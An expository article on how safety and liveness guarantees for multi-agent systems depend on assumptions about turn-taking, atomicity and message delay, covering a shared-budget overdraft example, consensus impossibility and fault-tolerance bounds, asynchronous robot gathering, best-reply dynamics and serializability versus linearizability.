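# How Multi-Agent Safety Guarantees Depend on Turn-Taking and Timing

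## Safety guarantees and their assumptions about time

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, such as robots, vehicles or computer programs, that act in the same environment. Researchers can prove that some of these systems are safe, for example that drones will not collide or that programs sharing an account will not overdraw it. Such a proof concerns a mathematical model of the system, which must specify when each agent observes its environment, when it acts and how soon the others can know of the action. Many models simply assume that all agents move in step, that they take turns, or that each one reads and writes in a single action that nothing can interrupt. Real agents often do none of these things, in which case the proof is correct for the model but does not guarantee that the real system is safe.

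A shared budget illustrates the difficulty. Two agents, A and B, may both spend from a budget of 100, and the balance must never fall below zero. Each agent checks the balance, then pays out 60 if the balance is at least 60 and declines otherwise. Since each agent must check before it pays or declines, their four steps can occur in six orders.

| Order of steps | A's check finds | B's check finds | Final balance |
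|---|---|---|---|
| A checks, A pays, B checks, B declines | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| B checks, B pays, A checks, A declines | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| A checks, B checks, A pays, B pays | 100 | 100 | −20 |
| A checks, B checks, B pays, A pays | 100 | 100 | −20 |
| B checks, A checks, A pays, B pays | 100 | 100 | −20 |
| B checks, A checks, B pays, A pays | 100 | 100 | −20 |

The rule holds in the top two rows, where one agent finishes before the other begins, and fails in the other four, where both agents check the balance before either pays. Both agents follow their instructions in every row. Each check is accurate when made, but in the failing rows the agent that pays last relies on a figure of 100 after the balance has dropped to 40. That figure is a stale read, meaning an observation that another agent has made out of date before its holder acts on it.

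### What a proof has to cover

"Never below zero" is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for instance that every valid bill gets paid. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) drew this distinction for concurrent programs, and the two kinds of property need different proofs. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) points out that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. Two agents that never pay anyone, for example, will never overdraw. A deadline such as "a result within two seconds" is also a safety property, although it requires something good to happen, because a run can break it at a definite moment.

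Safety proofs usually use an invariant, a condition on the shared state that is true at the start and that every step preserves. If check and payment form one step, it is easy to show that the balance never falls below zero, because it starts at 100 and a step subtracts 60 only from a balance of at least 60. If they are separate steps, the proof also needs a condition for an agent that has passed its check but not yet paid. The natural one is that the balance is still at least 60. A's check makes this true, but B's payment then takes the balance from 100 to 40 and makes it false.

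Lamport's method includes a test for this problem. After showing that each process's conditions survive its own steps, the prover must show that no step of another process can make them false. Lamport's example passes this test. A producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out, and the producer checks for room before adding anything. The check may be out of date by the time the producer acts, but the consumer can only have made more room. In the budget example, the other agent's step leaves less money than the check found, so the condition can become false.

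Stale information is not harmful in itself. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions. An agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and may go into use. The snapshot's version number can then change because of an audit update, which leaves the snapshot fit for use, or because of a failed validation, which makes using it unsafe. A guard that checks only the version number cannot distinguish these two cases.

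A schedule is the order and timing in which agents observe, decide, act and receive messages. Each row of the table is one schedule. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) follows the common practice of writing even simultaneous events one after another, in arbitrary order. This gives essentially the same behavior and lets a proof handle one event at a time. A model admits some schedules and excludes others. A safety proof must cover every schedule the model admits, because a single one that reaches a bad state refutes the claim that no bad state is reachable. Testing is a poor substitute for a proof because the number of schedules grows so quickly. Five agents with two steps each can interleave in 113,400 ways, and ten agents in more than two quadrillion.

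Experts can also overlook a schedule that breaks a guarantee. *Byzantine Resilience of Robot Gathering under Round-Robin Scheduling* (Frei, Sudo and Wada, 2026) refutes a claim in a 2006 paper by Défago, Gradinariu, Messika and Raipin-Parvédy. The robots are points in a plane that repeatedly look, compute a destination and move. The claim was that any odd number of robots, five or more, could gather by heading for the most crowded point despite one faulty robot, provided that they move one at a time and every robot keeps getting turns. In the counterexample, two honest robots are at a point p and two are at a point q. The faulty robot moves to p just before the pair there look, then to q just before the other pair look, and repeats this forever. Every honest robot therefore finds itself at the most crowded point and stays where it is.

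The robots take turns throughout, and the order of those turns causes this failure of liveness. In a fixed cyclic order, the same strategy withstands one faulty robot because all the honest robots move between the faulty robot's consecutive turns.

### Four assumptions about timing

"Synchronous" can refer to several different assumptions, which the budget example helps separate. One is lock-step rounds, in which all agents observe the same state and then all act before any of them observes again. A and B therefore both check the budget before either makes a payment, as in the four failing rows. Lock-step rounds do not prevent the overdraft, and they guarantee it if both agents want to spend in the same round.

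When agents act one at a time, each agent finishes, and the others can see the result, before the next agent observes. So only the top two rows remain, and the rule holds in both.

A method proved to work when agents take turns can fail when they move in lock-step, and the reverse is also true. Suppose two robots are trying to meet. If each is told to go to the midpoint between them, they meet at once in lock-step, but when they take turns, each move only halves the distance and they never meet. If each is told to go to where the other one stands, they meet when they take turns but swap places forever in lock-step. *Hardwired Pattern Formation by Mobile Robots with Common Unit Distance* (2026) recounts a result of Suzuki and Yamashita that no method works for robots with neither memory nor a common coordinate system if the scheduler may wake either robot or both in each round.

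What robots can do can depend heavily on whether they act simultaneously or in turns. *Universal Dancing by Luminous Robots under Sequential Schedulers* (Feletti, Flocchini and colleagues, 2025) discusses the task of forming any pattern from any starting position. Memoryless robots in lock-step cannot do this in general, even with a leader and agreed coordinates, but if they take turns they can form every pattern except a single point. Turn-taking breaks symmetry, which can otherwise last forever because robots that look at the same moment from symmetrical positions may make symmetrical moves.

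*Fault and Byzantine Tolerant Self-stabilizing Mobile Robots Gathering* (2016) notes that an algorithm that is correct under one scheduler stays correct under any scheduler that allows only some of the same schedules. A guarantee proved in a model therefore carries over to a real system if the model allows every schedule the system can produce. With two or more agents, this reasoning does not carry guarantees between lock-step and one-at-a-time scheduling, because neither allows all of the other's schedules.

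A step is atomic if no other agent's action can interrupt it, and a safety guarantee depends on whether that step includes observation, decision and action or only some of them. In Harvard's *CS 61 Bank* course notes, which cover the same kind of account, each read and write of the balance is atomic, but the balance can still go negative because another withdrawal can occur between the test and the subtraction. *Two-Robot Computational Landscape* (2025) distinguishes models in which only moving is atomic, models in which computing and moving are atomic together, and models in which looking, computing and moving are all atomic together. The budget guarantee requires the last of these.

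If the payment itself is also split into a read, a subtraction and a write, the outcome is worse and the rule does not detect it. Both agents read 100, subtract 60 and write 40, so the recorded balance is 40 after 120 has been paid out. Lamport found that splitting updates to the producer's counter in this way made no essential difference, but only the producer writes to that counter, while both agents here write to the balance.

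On a single account, agents that check and pay in one atomic step keep the rule. The outcome is serializable, meaning that the same agents acting one at a time, in some order, could have produced it. (Linearizable is the related term for a shared object whose overlapping operations each appear to happen at one instant.) But atomicity doesn't guarantee that one agent promptly sees another's payment. Suppose A and B each hold a copy of the balance, and the copies sync only occasionally. Each agent can check and pay on its own copy without interruption, and together they can still spend 120.

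Bounded delay is a known upper limit on how long a message or a step can take. The limit alone does not prevent overspending, since both agents can check the budget within it, but it does let them schedule turns. If a check and payment always finish and become visible to the other agent within one second, and both agents can read the same clock, then A can start only on even seconds and B only on odd ones. They then act one at a time for as long as the limit holds. If a payment takes a second and a half, the failing rows become possible again. Under partial synchrony, a weaker assumption, a limit exists but is unknown or holds only from some unknown time on, so nobody can choose the length of the time slots in advance.

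The meaning of "semi-synchronous" varies between sources. Aspnes uses it for a system with unpredictable but bounded message delays. In the robot literature, it means that an arbitrary group of robots wakes in each round and acts in full synchrony.

Programmers usually use a lock to make agents act one at a time. A University of Washington course reading compares a lock to a do-not-disturb sign. An agent hangs the sign on the account before checking it and removes the sign after making its payment, and anyone who finds the sign up waits. Waiting takes time, and locks can also cause deadlock, a state in which agents wait on each other and none can proceed, so a lock that protects safety can undermine liveness. In MIT's *Reading 16* (2026), from a course on software construction, two library users each keep a book that the other needs and wait forever.

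### How the assumptions fail

Steps overlap whenever agents work at the same time and nothing makes them wait. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a version of the budget in which the conflict is harder to spot. A team has spent 9 of the 10 credits it may spend in a day. One agent asks to move 1 credit out of Alice's account, and another asks to move 1 out of Bob's. Both checks use the total of 9 and pass, both transfers go through, and the team has spent 11. The agents share the daily total, but the transfers touch different accounts, so a system that compares only the writes to those accounts finds no conflict. If a person has to approve a transfer, the gap between check and payment lasts as long as the approval takes.

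The bad order can also be common. In Khan's (2026) *Token Budgets*, agents that shared a spending cap overspent in all 30 trials without proper locking and in none of the 30 trials with a correctly locked counter.

Late messages cause the same failure even when the agents' work does not overlap. If A pays at 12:00 but B's copy of the balance is not updated until 12:05, B sees the old balance when it checks at 12:02. Delay also affects the sender, which in Aspnes's basic model cannot tell when its messages arrive. Zheng and colleagues describe a practical consequence, in which a reply times out after the write has already taken effect. An agent that assumes the payment failed and tries again may pay twice. In an asynchronous system, delays have no bound, so no waiting time is long enough to rule out a slow reply.

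An opponent may also choose the timing. *On Asynchrony, Memory, and Communication* (2023) assumes that an adversarial scheduler controls when robots wake and synchronize, and that it picks the worst timing the model allows. Feletti and colleagues let such a scheduler set the order of turns, provided every robot keeps getting turns. In a proof, this is a way of saying "for all schedules". In a deployed system, the opponent is real if someone who gains from the overdraft can influence when requests arrive. Suppose the gap between check and payment is a millisecond and each agent pays once an hour at a random moment. Years of records might well show no overdraft. But an attacker who can trigger both requests together does not have to wait for them to coincide, so the clean record is no evidence about whether the system would withstand such an attack.

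### Assumptions inside the model

A timing assumption does little harm when it is listed as a premise, because readers can compare it with their own system. Lamport, for example, explicitly assumed that reading and setting the two counters are indivisible operations. An assumption that is part of the model's definition is easier to miss.

*Strategic Abilities of Asynchronous Agents* (Jamroga, Penczek and Sidoruk, 2020) identifies an assumption about time in the logics that researchers use to state what agents can achieve. A formula in such a logic can express that an autonomous taxi is able to drive so that nobody is ever killed. The traditional semantics interprets the formula using a global clock. At each tick, all agents choose an action and the whole system moves to its next state. A proof of the taxi formula under this semantics is therefore a result about lock-step rounds, although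 the formula itself contains no clock. Many real systems have no global clock. Removing the clock from the semantics requires some care. An earlier asynchronous semantics ignored runs that halt, so it counted some strategies that intuitively lose as winning.

A proof can also assume instantaneous broadcast without stating it. In Aspnes's basic model, every message has one sender and one recipient, so a broadcast must be built from separate messages. A proof might instead assume that when a controller withdraws a permission, all agents know it in the next state. On a real network, the withdrawal reaches some agents before others, and an agent that hasn't received it can act on a permission that no longer exists.

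Some guarantees in learning theory concern convergence rather than safety, but they can also depend on unstated assumptions about timing. In mean-field reinforcement learning, a method for training large populations of agents, each agent responds to the average action of its neighbors. Yang (2026) observes in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* that this requires all agents to act simultaneously, an assumption "seldom made explicit". If some agents sit out a step, the average is undefined. Filling the gaps with their most recent actions introduces a bias that does not shrink as the population grows, and it invalidates the guarantee that learning converges.

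Simulators can contain the assumption as well. *PettingZoo* (2020), which presents a software library for training several agents together, warns that game code rarely executes moves simultaneously, even when its interface presents them as simultaneous. If the program carries out Alice's move first and resolves conflicts in her favor, Bob acts on an observation that her move has already made out of date. *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (2020) describes a real instance in an open-source version of Cleanup, a widely used test environment, where a bug made the outcome depend on the order in which the program happened to list its agents. An interface that advances in steps also pauses the world while an agent thinks, so a safety test run through it never exposes the agent to changes that occur while it deliberates. In *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark that places AI agents in multiplayer shooter games,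 the game and each agent run on separate threads, so play continues while an agent reasons.

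## What theorems rule out when messages or moves can be late

For some tasks, theorists have proved that no method works without turn-taking, and their proofs identify which property a designer must give up. The best-known results concern agreement, in which several agents must settle on one answer. For example, two agents with a budget of 100 and two bills of 60 can afford only one bill, so they must choose the same one. The same problem arises in databases when a transaction involves several machines, which must either all install its results or all discard them.

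### Agreement with no limit on delay

In the standard version of the task, called consensus, each agent starts with a 0 or a 1 and must make a final decision for 0 or 1. Agreement is the safety property that no two agents decide differently. Termination is the liveness property that every agent that keeps running eventually decides. Both answers must also be possible, which rules out the trivial method of always answering 0. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic method can guarantee all three conditions if messages can take arbitrarily long and one agent may stop without warning.

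Their model's other assumptions favor the agents. Every message to a running agent eventually arrives, exactly once and uncorrupted. Each step is atomic, so an agent can receive a message, compute and send messages to all the others without interruption. But delays have no upper bound. The agents also have no synchronized clocks, so they cannot use time-outs, and they cannot distinguish an agent that has stopped from one that is slow.

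The proof concerns undecided states, from which the agents could still reach either answer, depending on the order of events. It first shows that at least one starting state is undecided. With three agents, the possible starting values include 000, 100, 110 and 111. Suppose that 000 leads to the answer 0 and 111 to the answer 1. If no starting state is undecided, two neighbors in this list must lead to different answers. Suppose that 100 always leads to 0 and 110 to 1. These states differ only in the second agent's value. If the second agent stops before it sends anything, the other two must still decide, because the method is supposed to tolerate one stopped agent. They can't tell which of the two states they started in, so they give the same answer in both, which contradicts the assumption that the answers differ.

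The next part of the proof shows that one well-timed delay can always keep the system undecided. Suppose the system is undecided and a message m is waiting for agent p. The scheduler must eventually deliver m, and the goal is for the system to still be undecided afterwards. Suppose this is impossible, so that delivering m settles the answer no matter when it happens. Since both answers are still reachable, there must be a critical moment when delivering m immediately leads to one answer, say 0, but delivering it just after one other event e leads to 1.

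If e is a step by an agent other than p, the order of e and m makes no difference, because neither agent has yet learned what the other did. Both orders produce the same state, which would have to lead to both 0 and 1. If e is a step by p, suppose p pauses before taking either step. The others cannot distinguish this from a stop, so they must eventually decide without p. If they decide 0, p can resume with e and then m, which commits the system to 1. If they decide 1, p can resume with m, which commits the system to 0. Every case ends in a contradiction, so there is always a suitable moment to deliver m.

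The scheduler repeats this forever, serving the agents in rotation and delivering each agent's oldest message. Every agent keeps running and every message arrives, but no agent ever decides. The mere possibility that p could stop is enough to allow this, because the others must be ready to decide without p.

The theorem rules out guaranteed termination but not agreement. A method that waits for every agent's vote never produces conflicting decisions, but it may wait forever. Database commit protocols already had this problem in practice. Fischer and colleagues describe a "window of vulnerability" in the protocols of the time, when one slow process can hold up all the others. Their theorem implies that every asynchronous commit protocol has such a window.

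Agents sharing a budget can therefore avoid an overdraft however long the delays, if they are willing to leave bills unpaid. But two vehicles that must agree on which one brakes before they reach a crossing may collide if their protocol does not terminate in time.

The endless run also requires a scheduler that picks the right delay every time. Fischer and colleagues caution that their result does not mean such problems are unsolvable in practice. They suggest more realistic assumptions about timing, or weaker requirements such as termination with probability 1. They also give a method that always reaches a decision if a majority of the agents are alive at the start and none stops later. Agents that are absent from the start are therefore much easier to handle than one that may stop partway through.

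### Agreement when delays are eventually limited

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, introduced the intermediate assumption of partial synchrony and determined how many faulty agents a method can tolerate under it. They describe partial synchrony as a game between a designer and an adversary. If the delay limit is known, the adversary names it and the designer then supplies a method for that limit, but if it is unknown, the designer must supply the method first. In another version, the designer knows the limit but the adversary chooses when it starts to hold. The limit then needs to hold only long enough for the agents to decide.

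A method that is correct in this last version keeps agreement even if the limit never takes effect. If two agents disagreed in such a run, they would do so at a definite moment, and the limit could still take effect afterwards. The model allows a run that continues that way, so the method would not be correct in the model. *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), a prize citation from the DISC conference, credits the work with contributing to the understanding that safety can hold at all times while progress comes during stable periods.

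Methods designed for a known limit do not have this protection. They rely on the fact that, with a known limit, an agent that has not replied in time must be faulty. Suppose A proposes bill 1 and B proposes bill 2, and the account pays any bill that either agent approves. Each agent sends its proposal to the other, waits one second, and approves the lowest-numbered bill it knows about. If it hears nothing, it assumes that the other agent has stopped and approves its own proposal. This works, even if one agent stops, as long as messages take less than a second. If both messages take a second and a half, A approves bill 1, B approves bill 2, and 120 leaves an account that held 100. The agents have failed to agree, although neither was faulty.

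Dwork and colleagues reject the idea of rescuing the proof by counting everyone involved in a late message as faulty. If the assumed limit on message delay is too short, every agent may soon count as faulty. A consensus guarantee does not cover the decisions of faulty agents, so the theorem would remain true but no longer cover any of them. Blum, Katz and Loss (2019), in *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees*, likewise warn that protocols designed for synchronous networks are generally insecure when the network is not synchronous. A longer time-out makes the failure rarer but also makes the agents wait longer whenever one of them really has stopped.

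Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring enough agents to take part in each decision. Suppose there are three agents, of which at most one may stop. The agents take turns as leader, and each tells the leader which values it would accept. If at least two would accept some value v, the leader may propose it. An agent that receives the proposal locks v, meaning it will not accept any other value for the time being, and confirms this to the leader. The leader decides v when it has two confirmations.

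From then on, at most one agent is free to accept a different value, but a new proposal needs two. An agent releases its lock only if it learns of a lock on another value from the same or a later turn, and no such lock can arise after a decision. If late messages cause a leader to fail, the next one tries. Once the delay limit takes effect, every running agent decides within 4(n + 1) rounds of messages, where n is the number of agents. For three agents, the limit is 16 rounds. This protection requires at least three agents.

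The following table gives the smallest number of agents a deterministic method needs to tolerate t faulty ones, where t is at least 1. An entry of t means that any number of the agents may be faulty.

| Fault | Known delay limit | Partial synchrony | No delay limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents stop | t | 2t + 1 | Impossible |
| Agents fail to send or receive some messages | t | 2t + 1 | Impossible |
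| Agents are malicious, messages carry signatures | t | 3t + 1 | Impossible |
| Agents are malicious, no signatures | 3t + 1 | 3t + 1 | Impossible |

The bound of 2t + 1 generalizes the example of the two bills. If there are only 2t agents, each half must be able to decide alone, because the other half may have stopped. If messages between the halves are only late, both halves decide, and they may decide differently.

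For malicious agents, the argument requires three groups of at most t agents each. With five agents, of which up to two may be malicious, the groups could be {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5}.

Suppose agents 4 and 5 have stopped and agents 1, 2 and 3 start with 0. These three must decide, and they must decide 0, since 4 and 5 might only be slow and might also have started with 0. By the same reasoning, if agents 1 and 2 have stopped and the other three start with 1, those three decide 1.

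Now suppose that no agent has stopped, agents 1 and 2 start with 0, agents 4 and 5 start with 1, and agent 3 is malicious. Agent 3 acts toward 1 and 2 as if it had started with 0, and toward 4 and 5 as if it had started with 1. Messages between the two honest pairs are late. Agents 1 and 2 observe exactly what they would if 4 and 5 had stopped, so they decide 0. Agents 4 and 5 observe exactly what they would if 1 and 2 had stopped, so they decide 1, and the four honest agents disagree.

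Signatures do not prevent this, because agent 3 can sign both conflicting messages. The honest pairs would have to compare what they received, but their messages to each other arrive too late. With a known delay limit, agent 1 can forward agent 3's signed messages to agents 4 and 5 in time for everyone to see the contradiction.

A group of five agents can therefore tolerate two malicious members if messages are signed and the delay limit is known. The entry t in the table depends on a designated sender signing the starting values. Elsheimy, Kamp and colleagues (2026) give stricter bounds for consensus protocols in general: fewer than half of the agents can be corrupt under synchrony, and fewer than a third under asynchrony. Two corrupt agents out of five satisfy the first bound but not the second. Under partial synchrony, tolerating two malicious agents requires at least seven agents in total.

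A group of five with two malicious agents could still preserve agreement by requiring four signed votes for every decision. Any two sets of four voters share at least three agents, so two conflicting decisions could both pass only if at least one honest agent voted for both. If honest agents never do that, the group never disagrees. But the two malicious agents can then block every decision by staying silent. The theorem rules out guaranteeing both agreement and termination.

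The number of agents needed also depends on what is late. If messages arrive within a known time limit and only the agents' speeds are uncertain, Dwork and colleagues show that 2t + 1 agents with signatures can tolerate t faulty ones, under the same assumption about signed starting values. Five agents are then again enough to tolerate two faulty ones.

Blum and colleagues studied whether one protocol could tolerate s malicious agents on a synchronous network and still tolerate some number a if the network turns out to be asynchronous. This is possible exactly when a + 2s is less than n, the total number of agents. With five agents and s = 2, a must be 0, so a protocol that withstands two malicious agents on a synchronous network cannot be guaranteed to withstand any on an asynchronous one. Adding a sixth agent raises the maximum a to 1. Such protocols must make random choices, since Fischer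 and colleagues ruled out deterministic ones.

### Moving robots that act on old observations

In consensus, agents can protect safety by waiting for more votes. Robots that cannot communicate cannot do this, and a late move can break a safety property directly. *Separating Bounded and Unbounded Asynchrony for Autonomous Robots* (Kostitsyna, Navarra and colleagues, 2021) studies robots that learn about each other only by looking. Each robot repeats an observe-compute-move cycle and remembers nothing from earlier cycles. It sees only the robots within its range and may stop short of its computed destination. Observation is instantaneous, but computing and moving take time, so a robot may move based on an outdated observation.

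Researchers distinguish several scheduling models for such robots. All of them require that every robot keeps getting turns.

| Model | Schedules it allows |
|---|---|
| Fully synchronous | All robots carry out each cycle together, in lock-step rounds |
| Semi-synchronous | In each round, any subset of the robots carries out a cycle in lock-step while the others stay still |
| k-asynchronous | Cycles start at any time and may overlap, but at most k cycles of one robot can start during a single cycle of another |
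| Asynchronous | Cycles start at any time and last for any finite time, with no limit k |

The semi-synchronous model allows robots to move in lock-step rounds or one at a time, so a guarantee proved in it covers both. The limit k bounds delay in cycles instead of seconds. A robot may take an hour over one move, as long as no other robot begins more than k cycles during that hour.

The robots must gather, meaning come arbitrarily close together, although each sees only to a distance V. If the group splits into parts out of sight of each other, the robots in one part don't know where to find the others. Known algorithms therefore maintain the invariant that any two robots that start within sight of each other stay within sight. This invariant is a safety property, while gathering is a liveness property.

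A 1999 algorithm by Ando and colleagues keeps neighboring robots within visibility range V of each other in the semi-synchronous model. Each robot heads for the center of the smallest circle that encloses all the robots it sees. For each neighbor, it must also stay inside a disk of diameter V centered on the midpoint between the two. Two neighbors that wake in the same round see the same positions and compute the same disk. Both end the round inside it, so they are at most V apart. If only one wakes, the other stays where it was, which is also inside the disk.

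This argument requires both robots to use the same midpoint, which they may not do when their cycles overlap. Kostitsyna and colleagues give a counterexample with five robots in the plane, three of which never move. A similar counterexample on a line is easy to check. In it, V is 10 meters and the robots start at −10, 0, 6, 16 and 18. Only X, the robot at 0, and Y, the robot at 6, get turns.

| Event | Position of X | Position of Y | Distance |
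|---|---|---|---|
| Y observes and plans to move to 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| X observes and plans to move to −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Y arrives at 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Y observes again and plans to move to 9 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Y arrives at 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| X arrives at −2 | −2 | 9 | 11 |

When X observes, it sees robots from −10 to 6 and heads for the middle, −2. Y first sees robots from 0 to 16 and moves to 8. There it also sees the robot at 18, so it heads for 9. Each destination lies inside the disks that the robot computed. But X used the midpoint 3 and Y's second move used the midpoint 4, so the two robots end up 11 meters apart and out of each other's sight. The group has split, with two robots on the left and three on the right, and each part can now gather only by itself.

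If X and Y had each made only their first move, they would have ended exactly 10 meters apart, still in view. The invariant breaks because Y observes X after X has chosen its destination but before X has moved. Only one of Y's cycles starts during X's cycle, so even the 1-asynchronous model allows this schedule.

Kostitsyna and colleagues restore the guarantee with shorter moves. In their algorithm, a robot uses the distance to its farthest visible neighbor as its estimate of V and considers only neighbors more than half that distance away. For each of these neighbors, it defines a disk with a radius of one eighth of the estimate. The disk's edge touches the robot's position, and the disk extends toward the neighbor. The robot's destination must lie in all of these disks. For the k-asynchronous model, the robot shrinks the disks by a factor of k.

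The scaling ensures that k moves by one robot cover no more distance than a single unscaled move could. If one robot completes k cycles during a single cycle of another, the two together travel at most V/2, so a pair that comes within V/2 of each other cannot lose sight of each other. For pairs farther apart, the direction of the moves also matters. When cycles overlap in long chains, the proof supposes that two robots lose sight of each other and works backward from the first time this happens. At every earlier step they must already have been more than 0.96V apart, and at the start more than V apart, which contradicts the assumption that they could see each other then.

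In the example on the line, X and Y would not move, because each has distant neighbors on both sides and the disks share only the robot's own position. The robot at −10 would move toward X by 1.25 meters if k is 1 and by 0.125 meters if k is 10, so allowing for more overlap slows gathering. The designer must also know k in advance, and moves only slightly longer than the proof allows can leave robots unable to see each other.

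No choice of scaling works for the asynchronous model, where k has no limit. For that model, Kostitsyna and colleagues prove that no algorithm that tolerates small measurement errors can guarantee both gathering and the visibility invariant. In their proof, robot A can see robots B and C, and a long chain of robots starts at B and spirals around A. The scheduler lets A observe and choose a destination but delays its move. Meanwhile, the scheduler repeatedly activates the robots in the chain, so that B gradually moves around A while staying at almost the same distance. When A finally makes its planned move, B ends up outside its visibility range.

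The proof assumes that robots may misjudge distances by a small fraction and measure angles with slight distortion, but that their movements are exact. The robots may know V. The measurement errors allow the scheduler to force robots to move. A robot that sees two neighbors at what looks like distance V, at an angle that could belong to a regular polygon, cannot safely stay still, because it might be part of a polygon in which every robot has the same view. If they all stayed still, they would never gather. With exact measurements, robots might be able to encode information about the past in their positions, and the argument would no longer apply. The paper leaves open whether error-free robots can gather under unlimited asynchrony.

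The construction also needs a very large group. The chain must turn through a total of about 3π/8 radians as seen from A, and the number of robots in the proof grows exponentially as the bend between successive links shrinks. For a bend of 0.1 radians, the proof uses more than 130,000 robots, and it may require a smaller bend. The theorem therefore does not show that a group of ten robots would fail. The result also depends on the robots' limited sight, since the same algorithm gathers them in the fully asynchronous model if every robot can always see all the others.

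### Agents that keep adjusting to each other

Groups of agents can fail to settle even when nothing is late. *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (Jaggard, Schapira and Wright, 2011) studies agents that never fail and see each other's actions immediately. An agent observes, chooses and acts in one atomic step, but any subset of the agents may act at the same time. Each agent chooses its best reply, the action that serves it best given the others' current actions.

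Suppose two friends each use messaging app x or y, and each wants to use the same app as the other. Both using x and both using y are pure Nash equilibria, meaning that neither friend gains by switching alone. The friends start with different apps.

| Step | Friends reply in turn | Friends reply together |
|---|---|---|
| Start | x, y | x, y |
| 1 | y, y | y, x |
| 2 | y, y | x, y |
| 3 | y, y | y, x |

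Like two robots that each head for the other's position, the friends settle if they take turns and swap forever if they act together.

Other systems have the same problem. Jaggard and colleagues prove that if a system has two or more stable states, and each agent responds only to the recent actions of others, then some schedule can keep the system changing forever while still giving every agent infinitely many turns. Like the proof by Fischer and colleagues, theirs keeps the system in states from which the outcome is still open. But the cause here is the simplicity of the agents' rules. Without failures, they could otherwise easily agree by letting one agent collect all the starting values and announce a decision.

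Both restrictions on the rules are necessary for the theorem. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues, 2015), a longer version of the work, gives an example with two agents. The first agent always copies the second, and the second chooses y if it has ever seen the first switch from x to y, and x otherwise. This pair settles under every schedule that keeps giving both agents turns, because the second agent remembers an event from arbitrarily long ago. An agent that takes its own current action into account can also avoid the theorem's conclusion, for example by refusing to switch.

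Some systems are certain to settle if there is a limit on how long an agent can go without a turn. In one example with n agents, each chooses x if all the others use x, and y otherwise. This system always settles if every agent acts at least once in any n − 2 consecutive steps, but it may cycle forever if the limit is n − 1 (three and four steps, respectively, for five agents). Jaggard and colleagues also construct systems that settle under limits that grow exponentially with the number of agents, yet can cycle when the limit is one step longer. Success in a test with one limit is therefore weak evidence that a system will settle under a slightly longer one. Checking is also hard in general, because deciding whether such a system always settles is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

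These results also apply to routing on the Internet, where each network repeatedly picks its preferred route from those its neighbors offer. If more than one stable set of routes exists, the routes can keep changing forever. Network engineers call guaranteed convergence "safety", although it is a liveness property in the sense used here. Failure to converge can still undermine a safety argument that covers only the equilibria, because a cycling system passes through other states.

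No-regret learning rules are more robust. In the long run, an agent using one does about as well on average as it would have done with the best fixed action in hindsight. Jaggard and colleagues observe that this remains true when agents act at different times, provided there is a fixed limit on how long each can go without a turn. For a suitable version of regret, the frequencies with which the agents play each combination of actions then approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by systematically replacing one of its actions with another. This is a weaker form of convergence, because the agents may keep changing their actions.

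## When a proof about atomic steps survives concurrency

A safety proof is simplest when each agent observes, decides and acts in one atomic step. Designers often write such a proof and then let the agents' steps overlap. The proof still applies if every concurrent run has the same outcome as some run with atomic steps. Some invariants don't require this, because agents can work separately and combine their results later without violating the invariant.

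### Outcomes that match an order of turns

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together, such as the steps of paying a bill. Databases traditionally protect invariants by making transactions serializable, which means that a concurrent run has the same outcome as running the transactions one at a time in some order. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) explains why this is enough. If every transaction preserves the invariant when it runs alone, then so does any sequence of transactions, and so does any concurrent run with the same outcome.

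Bailis and colleagues also describe two transactions that conflict because each writes one item and reads the item that the other writes. Two robots could use such transactions to share a narrow bridge. Each robot has a flag, which starts down. Each raises its own flag, reads the other's, and crosses if the other's is down.

| A finds B's flag | B finds A's flag | Matching order of turns | Who crosses |
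|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Up | A, then B | A |
| Up | Down | B, then A | B |
| Up | Up | None | Neither |
| Down | Down | None | Both |

If each robot finds the other's flag down, they meet on the bridge, an outcome that no order of turns could produce. This can happen if each robot uses its own copy of the flags and the copies sync later. If each finds the other's flag raised, the outcome isn't serializable either, because the robot that went first would have found the other's flag down. But this outcome is safe because neither robot crosses. Serializability is therefore sufficient for this rule to keep the robots safe, but not necessary.

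Serializability also does not require the order of turns to match the order in which they occurred in real time. Suppose a controller withdraws a permission, and an agent that looks it up a minute later finds it still valid. This outcome is serializable because it is the same as if the lookup had come first. Linearizability rules it out, because each operation on a linearizable object must appear to happen at some instant between its start and its end.

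| Operation | Start | End | Results that linearizability allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller writes "withdrawn" | 0 s | 3 s | |
| Agent A reads | 1 s | 2 s | "Valid" or "withdrawn" |
| Agent B reads | 4 s | 5 s | "Withdrawn" |

Agent A's read overlaps the write, so it may return either "valid" or "withdrawn". If it returns "withdrawn", the write has taken effect by 2 seconds, and every read that starts later must also return "withdrawn". The guarantee covers only the read, so if A reads "valid" and acts on it at 10 seconds, A is acting on an outdated value.

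Programmers value linearizability because it lets them reason about complicated shared objects as if they were atomic. Golab, Higham and Woelfel (2011) note in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* that this works for any collection of individually linearizable objects. A program using linearizable objects can produce only results that it could also produce with atomic ones. So if no run with atomic objects ends in an overdraft, no run with linearizable objects does either, however long the delays.

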